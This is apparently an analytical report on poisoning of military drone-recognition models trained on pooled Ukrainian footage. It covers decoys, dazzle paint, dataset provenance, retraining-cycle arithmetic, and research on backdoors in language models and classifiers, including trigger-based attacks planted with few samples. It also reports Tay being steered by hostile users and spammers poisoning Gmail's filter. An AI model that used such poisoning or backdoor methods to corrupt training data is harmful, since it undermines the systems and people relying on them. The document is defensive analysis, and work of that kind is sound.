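If the platform allows screening programs, a company could do a fair amount of screening without its staff seeing the images. A program can group similar images, find near-duplicates, or list the frames where a model's output repeatedly differs from the label. It could return only frame numbers, which ministry staff could use to look up the images. The ministry would still need to limit what these programs report, because a detailed enough description of a frame is in effect a copy of it.

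The ministry can inspect all the footage, and may do so thoroughly, but if it is the only inspector, every company depends on the same organisation that accepted a faulty frame to find it. An outside engineer might recognise a fault that the ministry's annotators have learned to overlook, or might know that a supposed tank has the wrong number of wheels. With more than 30 companies on the platform, even a few people checking each company's share of the data would add many hours of inspection. However, more people would see sensitive footage.

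A fault can leave Ukraine in a trained model even if the footage stays there. Companies must be able to take trained models or their results away, or the three products now in combat would be of little use. Herranz warns that a model's weights can carry what it has learned out of the country while the raw video stays in Kyiv. He is mainly concerned with secrets and the right to reuse data, but the weights would also carry any backdoor.

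### Footage sold outside the government platforms

Enabled Intelligence, an American data-labelling company, added Ukrainian drone video to its commercial library in June 2026. Its founder, Peter Kant, said the collection held more than half a million hours of labelled video, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026). This appears to be the half-million-hour shared dataset mentioned earlier. It is available to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO-allied countries, UNITED24 Media reports.

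One person watching 2,000 hours of this video a year would need 250 years to see all of it once. "Already labelled" therefore probably means that software proposed many of the labels or that people labelled only selected frames, though whoever supplied the video may have helped the company label it.

Enabled Intelligence has not disclosed who supplied the Ukrainian footage, as both RBC-Ukraine and Herranz note. It could have come from a Ukrainian ministry, individual units, drone manufacturers or a combination of these. Under a separate arrangement, Palantir's government customers can send data to Enabled Intelligence for labelling, but Herranz found no evidence that the Ukrainian footage came through Brave1. The secrecy does not suggest that the data is bad, since Enabled Intelligence has experienced customers and a reputation to protect, including a contract worth up to $708 million with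 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government.

Herranz also discusses a September 2026 MIT Technology Review report on the emerging market for Ukrainian drone data. His company supplies AI training data, so he has a commercial interest in stricter standards, but his description of what is undisclosed is easy to check against the public accounts. A prospective buyer can learn the sensor type and label format and can ask for a price. The source of the footage, the authority under which it was collected, and the restrictions on its use are not public, though approved buyers may receive more information privately.

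To judge the risk of poisoning, a buyer would want to know at least:

- which flight each clip came from, even if a code replaces the unit's name, so that 60 frames of one field do not pass for 60 separate sightings
- roughly when and where the drone filmed it
- who or what proposed the label, and whether a person checked it
- what evidence confirmed the label, such as a thermal image or an inspected wreck
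- every later change, including cropping, compression and relabelling

Herranz recommends recording the observer, the method of verification, the degree of confidence and any dispute over a label, because combat data routinely includes decoys and camouflage. Preparing footage for training often involves cutting clips, removing duplicates and stripping metadata, so this information may no longer exist by the time the data is sold. A digital fingerprint of the original file would reveal later changes, but not whether the video shows a real target or a plywood decoy.

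If a buyer receives the actual files, its engineers can look at any frame, which is one advantage over a company using Avengers Labs. It is unclear whether Enabled Intelligence delivers the files or only gives access to them.

Passing data on can also make one source look like several. A crew's video of a decoy might reach DELTA, appear on Telegram a week later and end up in a commercial collection under another file name. A company that combined all three would count three sightings of the same decoy. Synthetic images make the source even harder to trace. Herranz warns that someone could train an image generator on combat footage and sell the pictures it produces. The buyer may have no sign that the original footage included a staged scene.

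### Russia's platform and the US Navy's Project AMMO

In October 2026, Russian state media reported that more than 40 organisations were on a Russian training-data platform. This count does not measure how many frames the organisations share or how often anyone retrains a model, and state media have an interest in showing that Russia is keeping up.

Independent analysts described weaker Russian systems in the spring. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russia was still trying to build unified, searchable databases like Ukraine's. Russian forces' heavy reliance on Western servers had made it harder to save footage from every drone. Samuel Bendett of CNA, an American research organisation, described Russian systems as a patchwork that mostly served higher command. The platform may have improved data sharing since then, or the 40 organisations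 it connects may still not share most of their video.

Ukraine also uses decoys and camouflage, so Russian developers face the same problem. If their data is still scattered, a scene staged by Ukraine would reach fewer Russian models, but anyone using the footage would also be less likely to compare it with another unit's footage of the same place.

The US Navy's Project AMMO retrains models that help underwater drones recognise mines, mostly in sonar images. Its developers say that producing and deploying an updated model once took up to six months and now takes days, which is a rare before-and-after comparison of update times. This does not mean that the Navy releases a new model every few days, and the figures do not include the time an enemy might spend preparing something for the drones to find.

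The poisoning risk depends more on which steps were shortened than on how many months were saved. Automating file transfer, training runs and model installation reduces waiting time without removing checks, and recording each version should make rollback easier. Cutting the time people spend examining new images would weaken the checking. A minefield may allow more careful labelling than a battlefield, because the Navy can sometimes send a second vehicle or a diver to a suspicious object. But the enemy still chooses the shape of its mines and can scatter harmless objects that resemble them.

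The Navy's surface fleet has a problem at an earlier stage, when data is collected. Steckler and Winter-Levy quote one of its technology chiefs as saying that it captures only tiny percentages of the roughly 150 terabytes of sensor data its warships produce each day. A force that can retrain in days but saves little of its own data has a strong reason to borrow or buy data from others, and any faults in that data would come with it.

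### When pooling spreads contamination and when it exposes it

About 40 companies will be training on Avengers Labs once the British ones join. Suppose each collected its own footage instead and had a 10% chance of accepting a set of staged frames in a given cycle. On average, four would end up with contaminated data, and the chance that all 40 would is practically zero if the cases were independent. If all 40 trained on one shared dataset with the same 10% chance, the average would still be four, but in any one cycle either all of them would have contaminated data or none would. An army that buys from several suppliers to avoid depending on one could lose that protection without realising it.

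A shared dataset may be more likely to contain a staged scene than one crew's footage, because it draws on more cameras. If 50 crews contribute and each has an independent 2% chance of filming a staged scene that annotators accept, the chance that the dataset contains at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Each staged scene would make up a smaller share of the shared dataset, but that dilution can be lost if a company selects only footage of a new paint scheme.

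A majority vote among several independent views can also correct a mistake. If three crews film the same object and each has a 20% chance of taking a decoy for a tank, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%, half the error rate of a single crew. But if the decoy is good enough to fool everyone who sees it from above, all three crews will be wrong together and the error rate stays at 20%. Adding one crew with a thermal camera would then help more than adding ten that fly at the same height with the same lens.

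Labels can depend on each other even when the videos are independent. If one model proposes labels for all three crews' videos and tired annotators accept its suggestions, all the labels reflect that one model's judgment. Voting across separately trained models has the same weakness, since ten models that learned from the same staged frames can all make the same mistake.

A large pool of training data protects better against ordinary labelling errors than against a backdoor with a carefully chosen trigger. If a model has learned to associate a white stripe with the class "decoy", thousands of correctly labelled pictures of unstriped tanks do little to correct it, because none of them shows the stripe. Correctly labelled pictures of real tanks with the stripe would help, but an enemy that planned ahead would keep those tanks out of sight until the attack.

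Pooling footage will mostly spread contamination if many companies train on the same frames, few people can inspect them, and copies of one video are mistaken for separate sources. It will mostly expose contamination if crews film the same objects independently, records show which flight each frame came from, and someone with access to those records looks for disagreements in the footage. Ukraine has the crews, and the ministry may have the records. Public accounts do not describe anyone making this comparison or partners inspecting the data independently, so on present evidence pooling seems more likely to spread contamination to the companies that use the data than to expose it. One thorough check inside the ministry could reverse that and protect all of them.

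A closed platform also makes it easier to repair models after someone finds a staged scene. Because every training run takes place there, the ministry could log which frames went into each company's model, remove the bad ones and tell the affected companies to retrain. A seller of copied footage could at best ask its customers to delete the clip, and could not reach anyone they had passed it on to.

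## Reported cases: battlefield deception and civilian systems misled through retraining

In 2026, Russian forces painted trucks with stripes, dressed mannequins as soldiers and set out inflatable weapons within view of Ukrainian drones. Footage of any of these could end up in a Ukrainian training set. But no public account offers evidence that Russia intended to affect training data, and most describe the aim as misleading the drones overhead.

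### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting pictures of trucks covered in bold, contrasting patterns. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick) describes Ural and KamAZ heavy trucks in at least two designs, one with mostly straight lines and the other with swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint resembles the dazzle camouflage that the British artist Norman Wilkinson developed for ships in the First World War. Dazzle paint made a ship's speed and heading hard for a submarine crew to judge, though it did not hide the ship.

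Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a repost of a France 24 article, quotes a Russian military blogger who said the stripes were meant to confuse enemy drones' guidance systems. It also cites a blogger who named the Hornet, an American-made drone that uses AI-assisted targeting in the last phase of flight. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, thought the purpose was almost certainly to complicate drone targeting. These bloggers and outside experts did not order the paint, but they all describe its purpose as evasion.

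How well the stripes work is unclear. One of the bloggers doubted that they would affect modern algorithms. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*, Major Mykola Kolesnyk insisted that his regiment would burn the trucks whatever their paint. He would have had reason to say this even if the stripes were causing trouble. Human pilots can also recognise a striped truck when a model does not, and RNL's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from the same Texas laboratory as Todd Humphreys, reports that people were still flying most battlefield drones remotely in July. Thermal cameras further limit the effect, since paint alone does little to hide a hot engine. None of these accounts compares detection rates for striped and plain trucks.

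Russia had tried something similar in 2023, when pictures showed its bombers with tyres on their wings. Observers thought the tyres were a defence against missiles and drones that match sensor images against stored ones. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane.

### Paint, retrain, repaint

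Humphreys described a repeating cycle to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory. Stripes defeat a model trained on plain trucks, developers retrain it once they have enough footage of striped ones, and the Russians then change the paint. Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks* that AI experts expect any vivid pattern to work for only a short time.

Painting a truck might take a day, while the defender has to notice the problem, develop a software fix and install it. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, estimates that developing the fix takes days to weeks and installing it takes hours. The time needed to notice the problem varies widely and depends partly on luck and on how often people make spot checks. Zebra stripes are easy to notice, but a dull net that breaks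 up a truck's shadow could go unnoticed for much longer, because a missed truck leaves no detection for anyone to check.

The two designs that Newdick described appeared within days of each other. Ukrainian developers could hardly have retrained on one before the other arrived, so the Russians were probably trying several patterns at once, not responding to a new model. According to the laboratory, Russian forces test new camouflage continuously, and Ukrainian forces confirm that they keep adapting. Humphreys's cycle is a well-informed explanation of what is probably happening, but nobody has published a dated example of a full cycle, in which a particular paint defeated a particular model version, a new version detected the paint, and the paint then changed.

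Retraining can also cause errors itself. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag things that look similar, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. This could happen even if annotators labelled every frame correctly. If most of the striped objects in the training data are military trucks, the model may learn to treat stripes as strong evidence of a military truck.

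An enemy that knew the new model had learned the stripes could paint them on old buses or plywood boxes to draw fire. Developers can reduce the risk by adding pictures of striped objects that are not trucks, but a team in a hurry may not have time to do this.

### Mannequins, inflatables and dummy launchers

In early November 2026 the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published footage of mannequins in military gear beside roads in occupied territory. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) explains that they imitate mobile fire teams, the small groups that Russia posts along supply routes to shoot down drones. Analysts from the channel guessed from the footage that Russia was probably trying to counter drones that detect and attack targets autonomously. But the mannequins might equally be meant for human pilots, because Ukrainian drone operators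 had been attacking real fire teams since at least May. The same uncertainty applies to the mannequins that Miller described in trenches.

Inflatable decoys have a longer history, and the supply seems to be growing. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reported in late November that China was delivering more and more inflatable models of military equipment to Russia to lure Ukrainian drones. A few days later, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* described a dummy launcher that Russian troops had left in plain view near much better-hidden real equipment.

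Russia also flies decoys. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, unarmed drones with a lens that makes them look like an armed Shahed on radar. He cites media reports that such decoys made up half of the swarms launched at Ukraine. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs at least several hundred thousand dollars. They are built mainly to deceive radar, but a model that guides an interceptor by camera also has to tell them apart from Shaheds.

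All these decoys can be useful without affecting training. An inflatable tank has served its purpose once a drone hits it, even if the crew then deletes the video. None of these reports suggests that Russia placed its decoys to influence training data, or describes an arrangement that would make sense only for that purpose.

### How a decoy gets into the next model

An enemy can influence training data without hacking anything. Suppose a Ukrainian drone films a dummy launcher, with a real one under a net at the edge of the same frame. The annotator draws a box round the dummy, labels it "launcher" and misses the real one. During training, the program treats every part of the image outside a box as background. The frame therefore pushes the model towards detecting dummies as launchers and ignoring real launchers under nets.

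Annotators can also make the opposite error. After seeing many inflatable tanks, they may mistake a real one for a decoy, especially if it has stood in the same place for a week with a cold engine. If they label it "decoy", the next model becomes slightly more likely to dismiss similar tanks. Russian troops could encourage this by parking real tanks among inflatables, which they might do anyway to protect the tanks from human pilots.

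When a larger share of the objects filmed are decoys, a larger share of "tank" labels are wrong, even if annotators are as careful as before. Suppose drones film 100 objects that look like tanks, 40 of which are decoys, and annotators judge 90% of both kinds correctly. They label 54 real tanks and 4 decoys "tank", so about 7% of the "tank" labels are wrong. If 80 of the 100 are decoys, they label 18 real tanks and 8 decoys "tank", and the share of wrong "tank" labels rises to about 31%. If Chinese deliveries shift the mix in this way, developers' data could get worse.

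Discarding doubtful frames would avoid some wrong labels, but would also remove many of the most useful examples. A correctly labelled picture of a new inflatable decoy helps the next model distinguish it from a tank. Maurin, who runs a company that makes decoys, agrees. He suggests that a new decoy may work when an enemy first encounters it, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise it. He presents the effects on automated classifiers as hypotheses, not observed results.

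Enemy decoys become good training material if a thermal image or a later strike has confirmed which objects were real. Otherwise the annotator is guessing from pictures in which the decoys were designed to look real.

### Civilian systems that learned from hostile users

There are no public reports of poisoned military models, so the closest precedents are civilian systems that learned from data supplied by people who wanted them to fail.

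Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned partly from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, and it soon posted similar ones. Microsoft took it offline within a day, and its successor, Zo, avoided subjects such as politics. Hershkovitz uses Tay as an example of how quickly live contact with users can redirect a model. But Tay made some of its worst posts because users had told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning.

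Tay has little in common with a drone model. Its attackers could read its replies within seconds and adjust their messages. It changed while people were using it, so nobody could test a new version before release. Anyone could see that its posts were offensive, which helps explain why Microsoft reacted so fast, whereas a drone that flies past a tank without detecting it may give no sign that anything went wrong.

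Gmail offers a closer comparison. Email users can mark a message as "not spam", and the provider can use these reports as labels. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's security research site, advanced spam groups marked large amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the boundary Google's classifier drew between good and bad mail. This was dirty-label poisoning, and it used a button that every user had. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes this kind of attack, known as model skewing, as the most common form of poisoning. Bursztein was a security researcher at Google, so the company had evidently noticed at least some of the attempts.

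An email provider can weaken such an attack by limiting how much any group of accounts contributes to the training data. A comparable rule for drone footage would limit the number of frames from one field or one flight. Millions of honest Gmail users receive similar spam, so their labels can outweigh the attackers', whereas only one drone crew may see a particular decoy. However, Russian soldiers cannot label Ukrainian footage directly, the way spammers can label email. The closest they can come is to put a false caption on a Telegram clip that a Ukrainian volunteer might collect.

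Staged scenes resemble another attack on spam filters, which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, demonstrated in 2008 on SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words tend to appear in spam. The attacker sends junk messages full of words that also occur in legitimate mail. The victim correctly marks them as spam, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. A more focused version blocked particular messages that the attacker did not want the victim to receive.

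"Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter" (2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter unusable. The attack emails contained many words common in legitimate mail, so once they were correctly labeled as spam, the filter learned to block legitimate mail too. This is clean-label poisoning, in which the training labels are accurate but the model still learns the wrong lesson. An army could try the same thing by painting stripes on plywood tanks. Annotators would accurately mark them as decoys, and the retrained model might then classify real striped tanks as decoys. The 1% figure doesn't carry over to images, because SpamBayes counts words, while an object detector learns from shapes, textures and surroundings.

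Antivirus companies collect suspicious files from customers and exchange samples with one another, much as militaries pool drone footage. An attacker could alter a harmless program to resemble malware and submit it. A vendor that accepted the sample might start blocking the original program, and other vendors might copy the verdict without examining the file. Well-documented cases are harder to find than for spam, so this is better evidence that such an attack is possible than of how often it happens.

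### Would an enemy choose poisoning?

Bresnick and Probasco argue that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes it possible to use data corruption as a military strategy. They discuss decision-support systems in general, including the US military's Maven Smart System, not just drones. Hershkovitz calls poisoning a major strategic vulnerability that is no longer hypothetical. He reasons that an attacker may need only to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it, and that finding and repairing the damage takes the defender far more effort. A decoy in a field fits this description well. However, none of his main cases is military, so his conclusion about weapons is an inference.

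In his post for the Lieber Institute, Conti calls poisoning relatively cheap to carry out and expensive to detect. Yet his preferred method is a compromised engineer, which he admits is the hardest. These claims are consistent only if the low cost covers producing bad data but not getting it into the enemy's training set. As an alternative, he suggests small distortions that build up gradually. He writes that corrupted data may make misidentification more likely but would not guarantee it.

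Chinese military writing is the best public evidence that an army might want to poison data. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a May 2025 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, that recommended both inserting corrupted examples into an enemy's data and changing how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers listed data pollution and backdoors among the available techniques. These writers treat camouflage and poisoning as parts of the same effort.

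The exercises that Defense One describes mostly involve ordinary deception. In one, a commander set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The opposing side's AI-assisted targeting directed fire at the decoys, which revealed that side's firing points, and it lost more than half of its fire units. The deception worked during the exercise without the opposing side retraining anything. Chinese companies sell camouflage nets, signal jammers and inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts for this kind of deception, and they market their AI testing software as defensive.

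The case for evasion rests partly on cost. Zhang and colleagues concluded that computed patterns for hiding objects from AI are hard to design and use, and that ordinary methods are often cheaper and work better. They studied neither poisoning nor decoys. But if such patterns are seldom worth the effort when a net would work, poisoning seems even less attractive, because it must also work after the enemy has selected the frames, labelled them and trained the model.

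Evasion also requires less knowledge than poisoning. In a simple test with small everyday photographs, Zhang and colleagues attacked a classifier that was right 73% of the time. Attackers who knew everything about it reduced its accuracy to 8%, and attackers who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18%. The researchers altered the image files directly, so painting a real truck would not work as well, especially in rain. An army that wants to poison a model by staging scenes needs to know much more, including which footage the developers keep, how they label it and when they retrain.

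Battlefield deception gives faster feedback than attempts to mislead a model through its training data. Maurin recalls making a fake radio call near Pokrovsk in January 2025 and watching Russian soldiers leave a bunker in response within two minutes. An army that repaints its trucks can see within days whether more of them return, although pilots, weather and routes also affect losses. If it instead staged scenes to mislead a model in training, it would have to wait for a new model, and even then it might not know whether any developer had used the footage.

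Quick feedback made it easier for spammers to evade filters. According to 150sec, they began putting a unique invisible image in each message so they could see which messages had been opened and had therefore passed the filter. They could then test thousands of variants, and the number of extra words needed to get past a filter fell from hundreds to fewer than thirty. Email programs later cut off this feedback by blocking images until the user agreed to load them.

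In a Securelist article, Kaspersky considers poisoning far more dangerous than evasion for DeepQuarantine, one component of its spam filter, because an attacker cannot interact with that component directly and so cannot easily test tricks on it. Russia can test evasion against Ukrainian drones even if their software is encrypted, because the drones fly over Russian vehicles every day and each flight is a rough test of whatever paint or nets the vehicles carry. Russia learns more about the model when the drone attacks autonomously than when a human pilot chooses the target.

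An enemy who has broken into the training system has options besides poisoning. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers, if the attacker has access. An intruder could steal the footage or wipe the servers and see the result at once. Subtle poisoning would make more sense for an intruder who expected a long war and wanted the victim to keep trusting the model.

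The striped trucks fit the evasion argument much better than the backdoor one. An army that wanted to plant a backdoor would first show the pattern only on decoys and keep its real trucks plain. Russia put the stripes on working trucks straight away, which gave Ukraine correctly labelled examples of what it needed to learn. The dummy launcher may also have protected the equipment beside it on the same day.

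The Gmail case is the best evidence that attackers may try poisoning even when they can evade a model. Spammers tried to poison the filter although they could already get past it by rewriting their messages. Submitting false labels took them little effort, and they could check the result by sending more spam. A military attacker would come closer to these conditions if it had an agent among the annotators, or a captured, readable model on which to test each new version.

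An enemy can also combine evasion with poisoning. Russia already pays for paint and inflatables to deceive drones in flight, so arranging some of them to influence training would cost little more. Conti expects corrupted reconnaissance data to work best in combination with camouflage or decoys. Evasion becomes less effective once developers retrain on a new pattern, so an enemy facing quick updates has more reason to try to influence the updates themselves. The most likely form of deliberate poisoning may therefore be a small change to existing deceptions, such as putting the same odd marking on every decoy for a month.

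Some patterns would suggest such a plan. Decoys in many places might carry the same unusual marking, even where they protect nothing and are unlikely to attract a strike. The marking might then appear on real vehicles soon after Ukraine released a new model. Any one of these could be a coincidence or a supplier's habit, and Ukraine would need the date and place of each recording to notice that they occurred together.

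## Theory: how the length of the retraining cycle changes exposure

If the enemy puts the same odd marking on every decoy for a month and Ukrainian drones film some of them, the effect on the next model depends partly on how much weight developers give to new footage. The total harm also depends on how long a faulty version stays in use. No public source gives these figures for a fielded system, so the numbers below are invented for illustration unless a named study measured them.

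### What 400 frames amount to

Suppose an archive of 1,000,000 labelled frames gains a batch of 20,000, of which 400 show the marked decoys. If the training program picks examples evenly from all the data, about 0.04% of them are enemy-influenced. If it draws half its examples from the new batch, so that the model learns new paint quickly, the share rises to 1%, about 25 times as much, because the decoys appear in 2% of the batch.

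Choosing a different weight for the batch doesn't solve this, because the program treats staged and genuine frames alike. Suppose another 1,000 frames in the batch show real trucks in a new paint scheme. Their share of the examples also rises by a factor of about 25, from 0.1% under even sampling to 2.5% when half the examples come from the batch. To increase adaptation without increasing exposure, developers have to distinguish between frames within the batch, for example by giving extra weight only to those whose labels a thermal image or a later strike has confirmed.

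Favouring recent data can also help some classes and hurt others. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained a program to sort news headlines into categories, using either the latest month of data or the latest twelve. It got 59% of world news right with one month of data and 26% with twelve, but travel was more accurate with twelve months, at 62% against 52%. A drone developer could favour recent frames of trucks that Russia keeps repainting, and sample evenly across dates for vehicles that look the same as last year. Staged frames of the unchanged vehicles would then get no extra weight for being recent.

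A large archive may offer less protection than the 0.04% figure suggests. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of several sizes from scratch and added documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked on every size of model with 250, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models. If object detectors behave the same way, 400 poisoned frames would be about as dangerous in an archive of 10 million as in one of 1 million. However, the 400 frames may come from a handful of flights,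 which would make them less varied than 250 separate documents.

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits. The training data included 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label "7", and correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified 9.8% of test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when the patch was added to them. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. They argue that the original data gave the network two possible reasons for the label "7", the digit's shape and the patch, and that the clean pictures ruled out the shape.

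An archive full of unmarked tanks could do the same for a marking on decoys. From those tanks, the model would learn that a tank's shape alone doesn't mean "decoy", leaving the marking as the feature that separates decoys from tanks. This is an inference from a small classifier with false labels, but it suggests that a developer who trains a trial model on the fresh batch alone and finds nothing wrong can't assume the batch will be harmless once it joins the archive.

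### How long a contaminated version stays in service

Let T be the length of the retraining cycle in days. Suppose staged footage enters the dataset at a random point in a cycle. Someone discovers the staging D days later, perhaps because troops reach the field and find plywood decoys. The developers delete the frames, but units keep their current model until the next scheduled release.

Every version released during those D days contains the staged frames and stays in service for T days. On average, D/T releases fall within the D days, so contaminated versions spend (D/T) × T = D days in service, regardless of the length of the cycle.

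If developers discover the staged frames 45 days after they enter the training data (D = 45), a 14-day cycle produces three or four releases in that time, and contaminated versions are in service for 42 days (a 79% chance) or 56 days (21%). With a 180-day cycle, there is a 75% chance that no release falls within the 45 days and the staged frames never reach a drone. In the other 25% of cases, units use a contaminated version for 180 days, including at least 135 days after the developers have learned of the fault. The average time that contaminated versions are in service is 45 days under either cycle.

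The timing is very different, though, which matters to an enemy planning to use the marking in an offensive. Thirty days after the staging, the chance that a contaminated version is in service is 100% under the 14-day cycle and 17% under the 180-day cycle. After 120 days, the chance is zero under the 14-day cycle and 25% under the 180-day cycle. Fast retraining therefore suits an enemy that can stage footage shortly before it attacks, and slow retraining suits one that needs the effect to last.

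The tie on average depends on when people discover the staging and what they can do about it.

| Assumption | 14-day cycle | 180-day cycle | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery 45 days after the data enter, removal at the next release | 45 days | 45 days | Neither |
| Discovery 45 days after first use, removal at the next release | 56 days | 180 days | Speed |
| Discovery 45 days after the data enter, immediate rollback | 38 days | 5.6 days | Delay |
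| Discovery 45 days after first use, immediate rollback | 45 days | 45 days | Neither |
| As in the top row, but screening misses 40% of staged scenes in the short cycle and 20% in the long one | 18 days | 9 days | Delay |

*Expected days in service of contaminated versions, per staged scene.*

A shorter cycle is better when a fault is discovered through use. Ukrainian troops may never reach the field, so the first sign of trouble may be drones that ignore marked tanks. That can happen only after a release, so a long cycle no longer provides a chance to find the fault beforehand, but it still keeps the faulty version in service until the next release.

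When emergency rollback is possible, a longer retraining cycle has an advantage if people find the staged footage by examining the data. Under the 180-day cycle, the staged frames usually haven't entered a released model by then, and if they have, the developers can withdraw the model at once. The longer cycle loses this advantage if people discover the staging only by using the model. Rollback is also more disruptive under a longer cycle because the last clean version is older. If the fault comes to light 45 days after the first contaminated release, that version is 59 days old under the 14-day cycle and 225 days old under the 180-day one.

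Less screening also favours delay, but a shorter cycle doesn't necessarily mean less screening. If footage arrives at a steady rate and the same people check it, the batch and the time available shrink in proportion, so the time per frame stays the same. Five people working 40 hours a week have 400 hours in a 14-day cycle, or 72 seconds for each of 20,000 frames. Shorter cycles reduce the time per frame when each release requires a fixed amount of other work. If testing and installation take 100 hours per release, the 14-day cycle leaves 54 seconds per frame. A 180-day cycle leaves 71 seconds, because the same 100 hours are spread over about 257,000 frames. Automating the release work could recover most of the difference.

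Developers can also hold new footage back for a fixed period, which leaves time for a recheck without slowing releases. If they hold every frame for 30 days and still take 45 days to discover staging, contaminated versions are in service for an average of 15 days, whatever the cycle length. However, the hold puts every model 30 days further behind changes in the enemy's paint. Developers could exempt frames that already have independent confirmation.

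All these figures assume that a release trained without the discovered frames is clean. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining from scratch does not remove a trigger when some of the poison remains unidentified, because the new model learns the trigger again. If the developers find 300 of the 400 frames, the other 100 go into the next version's training data. Their alternative method removes a trigger from an already trained model using only the known poisoned examples. It reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method they built on.

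A backdoor may also fade if developers keep updating the same model with clean footage. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that three common types of backdoor did not survive successive training tasks, but it also presents an attack designed to last. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further clean training weakened a backdoor slowly and at an uneven pace. More frequent updates might therefore erase a crude attack sooner, unless each update reuses an archive that still contains the staged frames.

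### Does an attacker get more chances?

A 14-day retraining cycle produces about 26 releases a year, and a 180-day cycle produces about two. If each release gives the enemy an independent chance p of contaminating the model, the chance of at least one success in n releases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2%, this chance is about 41% over 26 releases and 4% over two.

Fast retraining looks ten times as risky here only because p is held constant as the cycle gets shorter. For staged scenes, a constant p would mean that six months of staging gives the enemy no better chance of poisoning a release than two weeks does. If the enemy instead has a 2% chance in every two-week period, a 180-day cycle contains about 13 such periods, so the chance per release is 1 − 0.98¹³, or 23%. The chance over two releases is again about 41%.

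A constant p per release fits an insider who can swap a file only while the team is assembling a new version, while a constant chance per week fits a soldier who puts out decoys every week. Shorter cycles could raise or lower p. Hurried checks would raise it, and so would the enemy's growing experience if it can tell from the drones' behaviour which of its scenes got past the checks. If p starts at 2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each release, the chance of at least one success over 26 releases is about 70%.

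An attack that needs several hundred frames in a single batch would be harder in a short cycle, because each batch is smaller. That protection is weak if the frames accumulate in the archive. Repeated attempts also may not be independent. If the same annotators see the same kind of decoy every fortnight, they will probably always accept it or always reject it, so 26 attempts a year would give the attacker little more chance of success than one.

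### The cost of a stale model

A longer retraining cycle also gives the model more time to become outdated. Suppose recall falls by 0.2 percentage points a day after each release as the enemy repaints its vehicles. The average loss over a cycle of T days is then 0.2 × T/2, which is 1.4 points for a 14-day cycle and 18 points for a 180-day one.

A backdoor that makes the model miss an extra 40% of marked tanks lowers overall recall by 2 points if 5% of tanks carry the marking. If the backdoored model is in service for 45 days a year, the average loss over the year is about 0.25 points, far less than the loss from staleness under the slow cycle. But staleness affects every day, while the enemy can choose when to use a backdoor. If the enemy marks every tank in one assault, the model misses an extra 40% of them on the day when detection matters most. An army could reasonably accept a somewhat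 stale model to reduce that risk, though waiting half a year would be hard to justify on these numbers.

If each release carries a fixed penalty, the best cycle length can be calculated. Let T be the cycle length in days, g the points of recall lost per day, and C the penalty for a release, including labour and the risk of shipping a fault. C is measured in point-days, so a penalty of 40 is as bad as losing 40 points of recall for one day. The average daily loss is gT/2 + C/T, which is lowest at T = √(2C/g). With g = 0.2 and C = 40, the best cycle is 20 days. If fear of poisoning quadruples the penalty for each release, the best cycle only doubles, to 40 days. If the enemy repaints four times as fast, it halves to 10 days. C should include poisoning risk only to the extent that releases themselves create it, because a risk that grows with the weeks of staging stays the same however often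 developers retrain.

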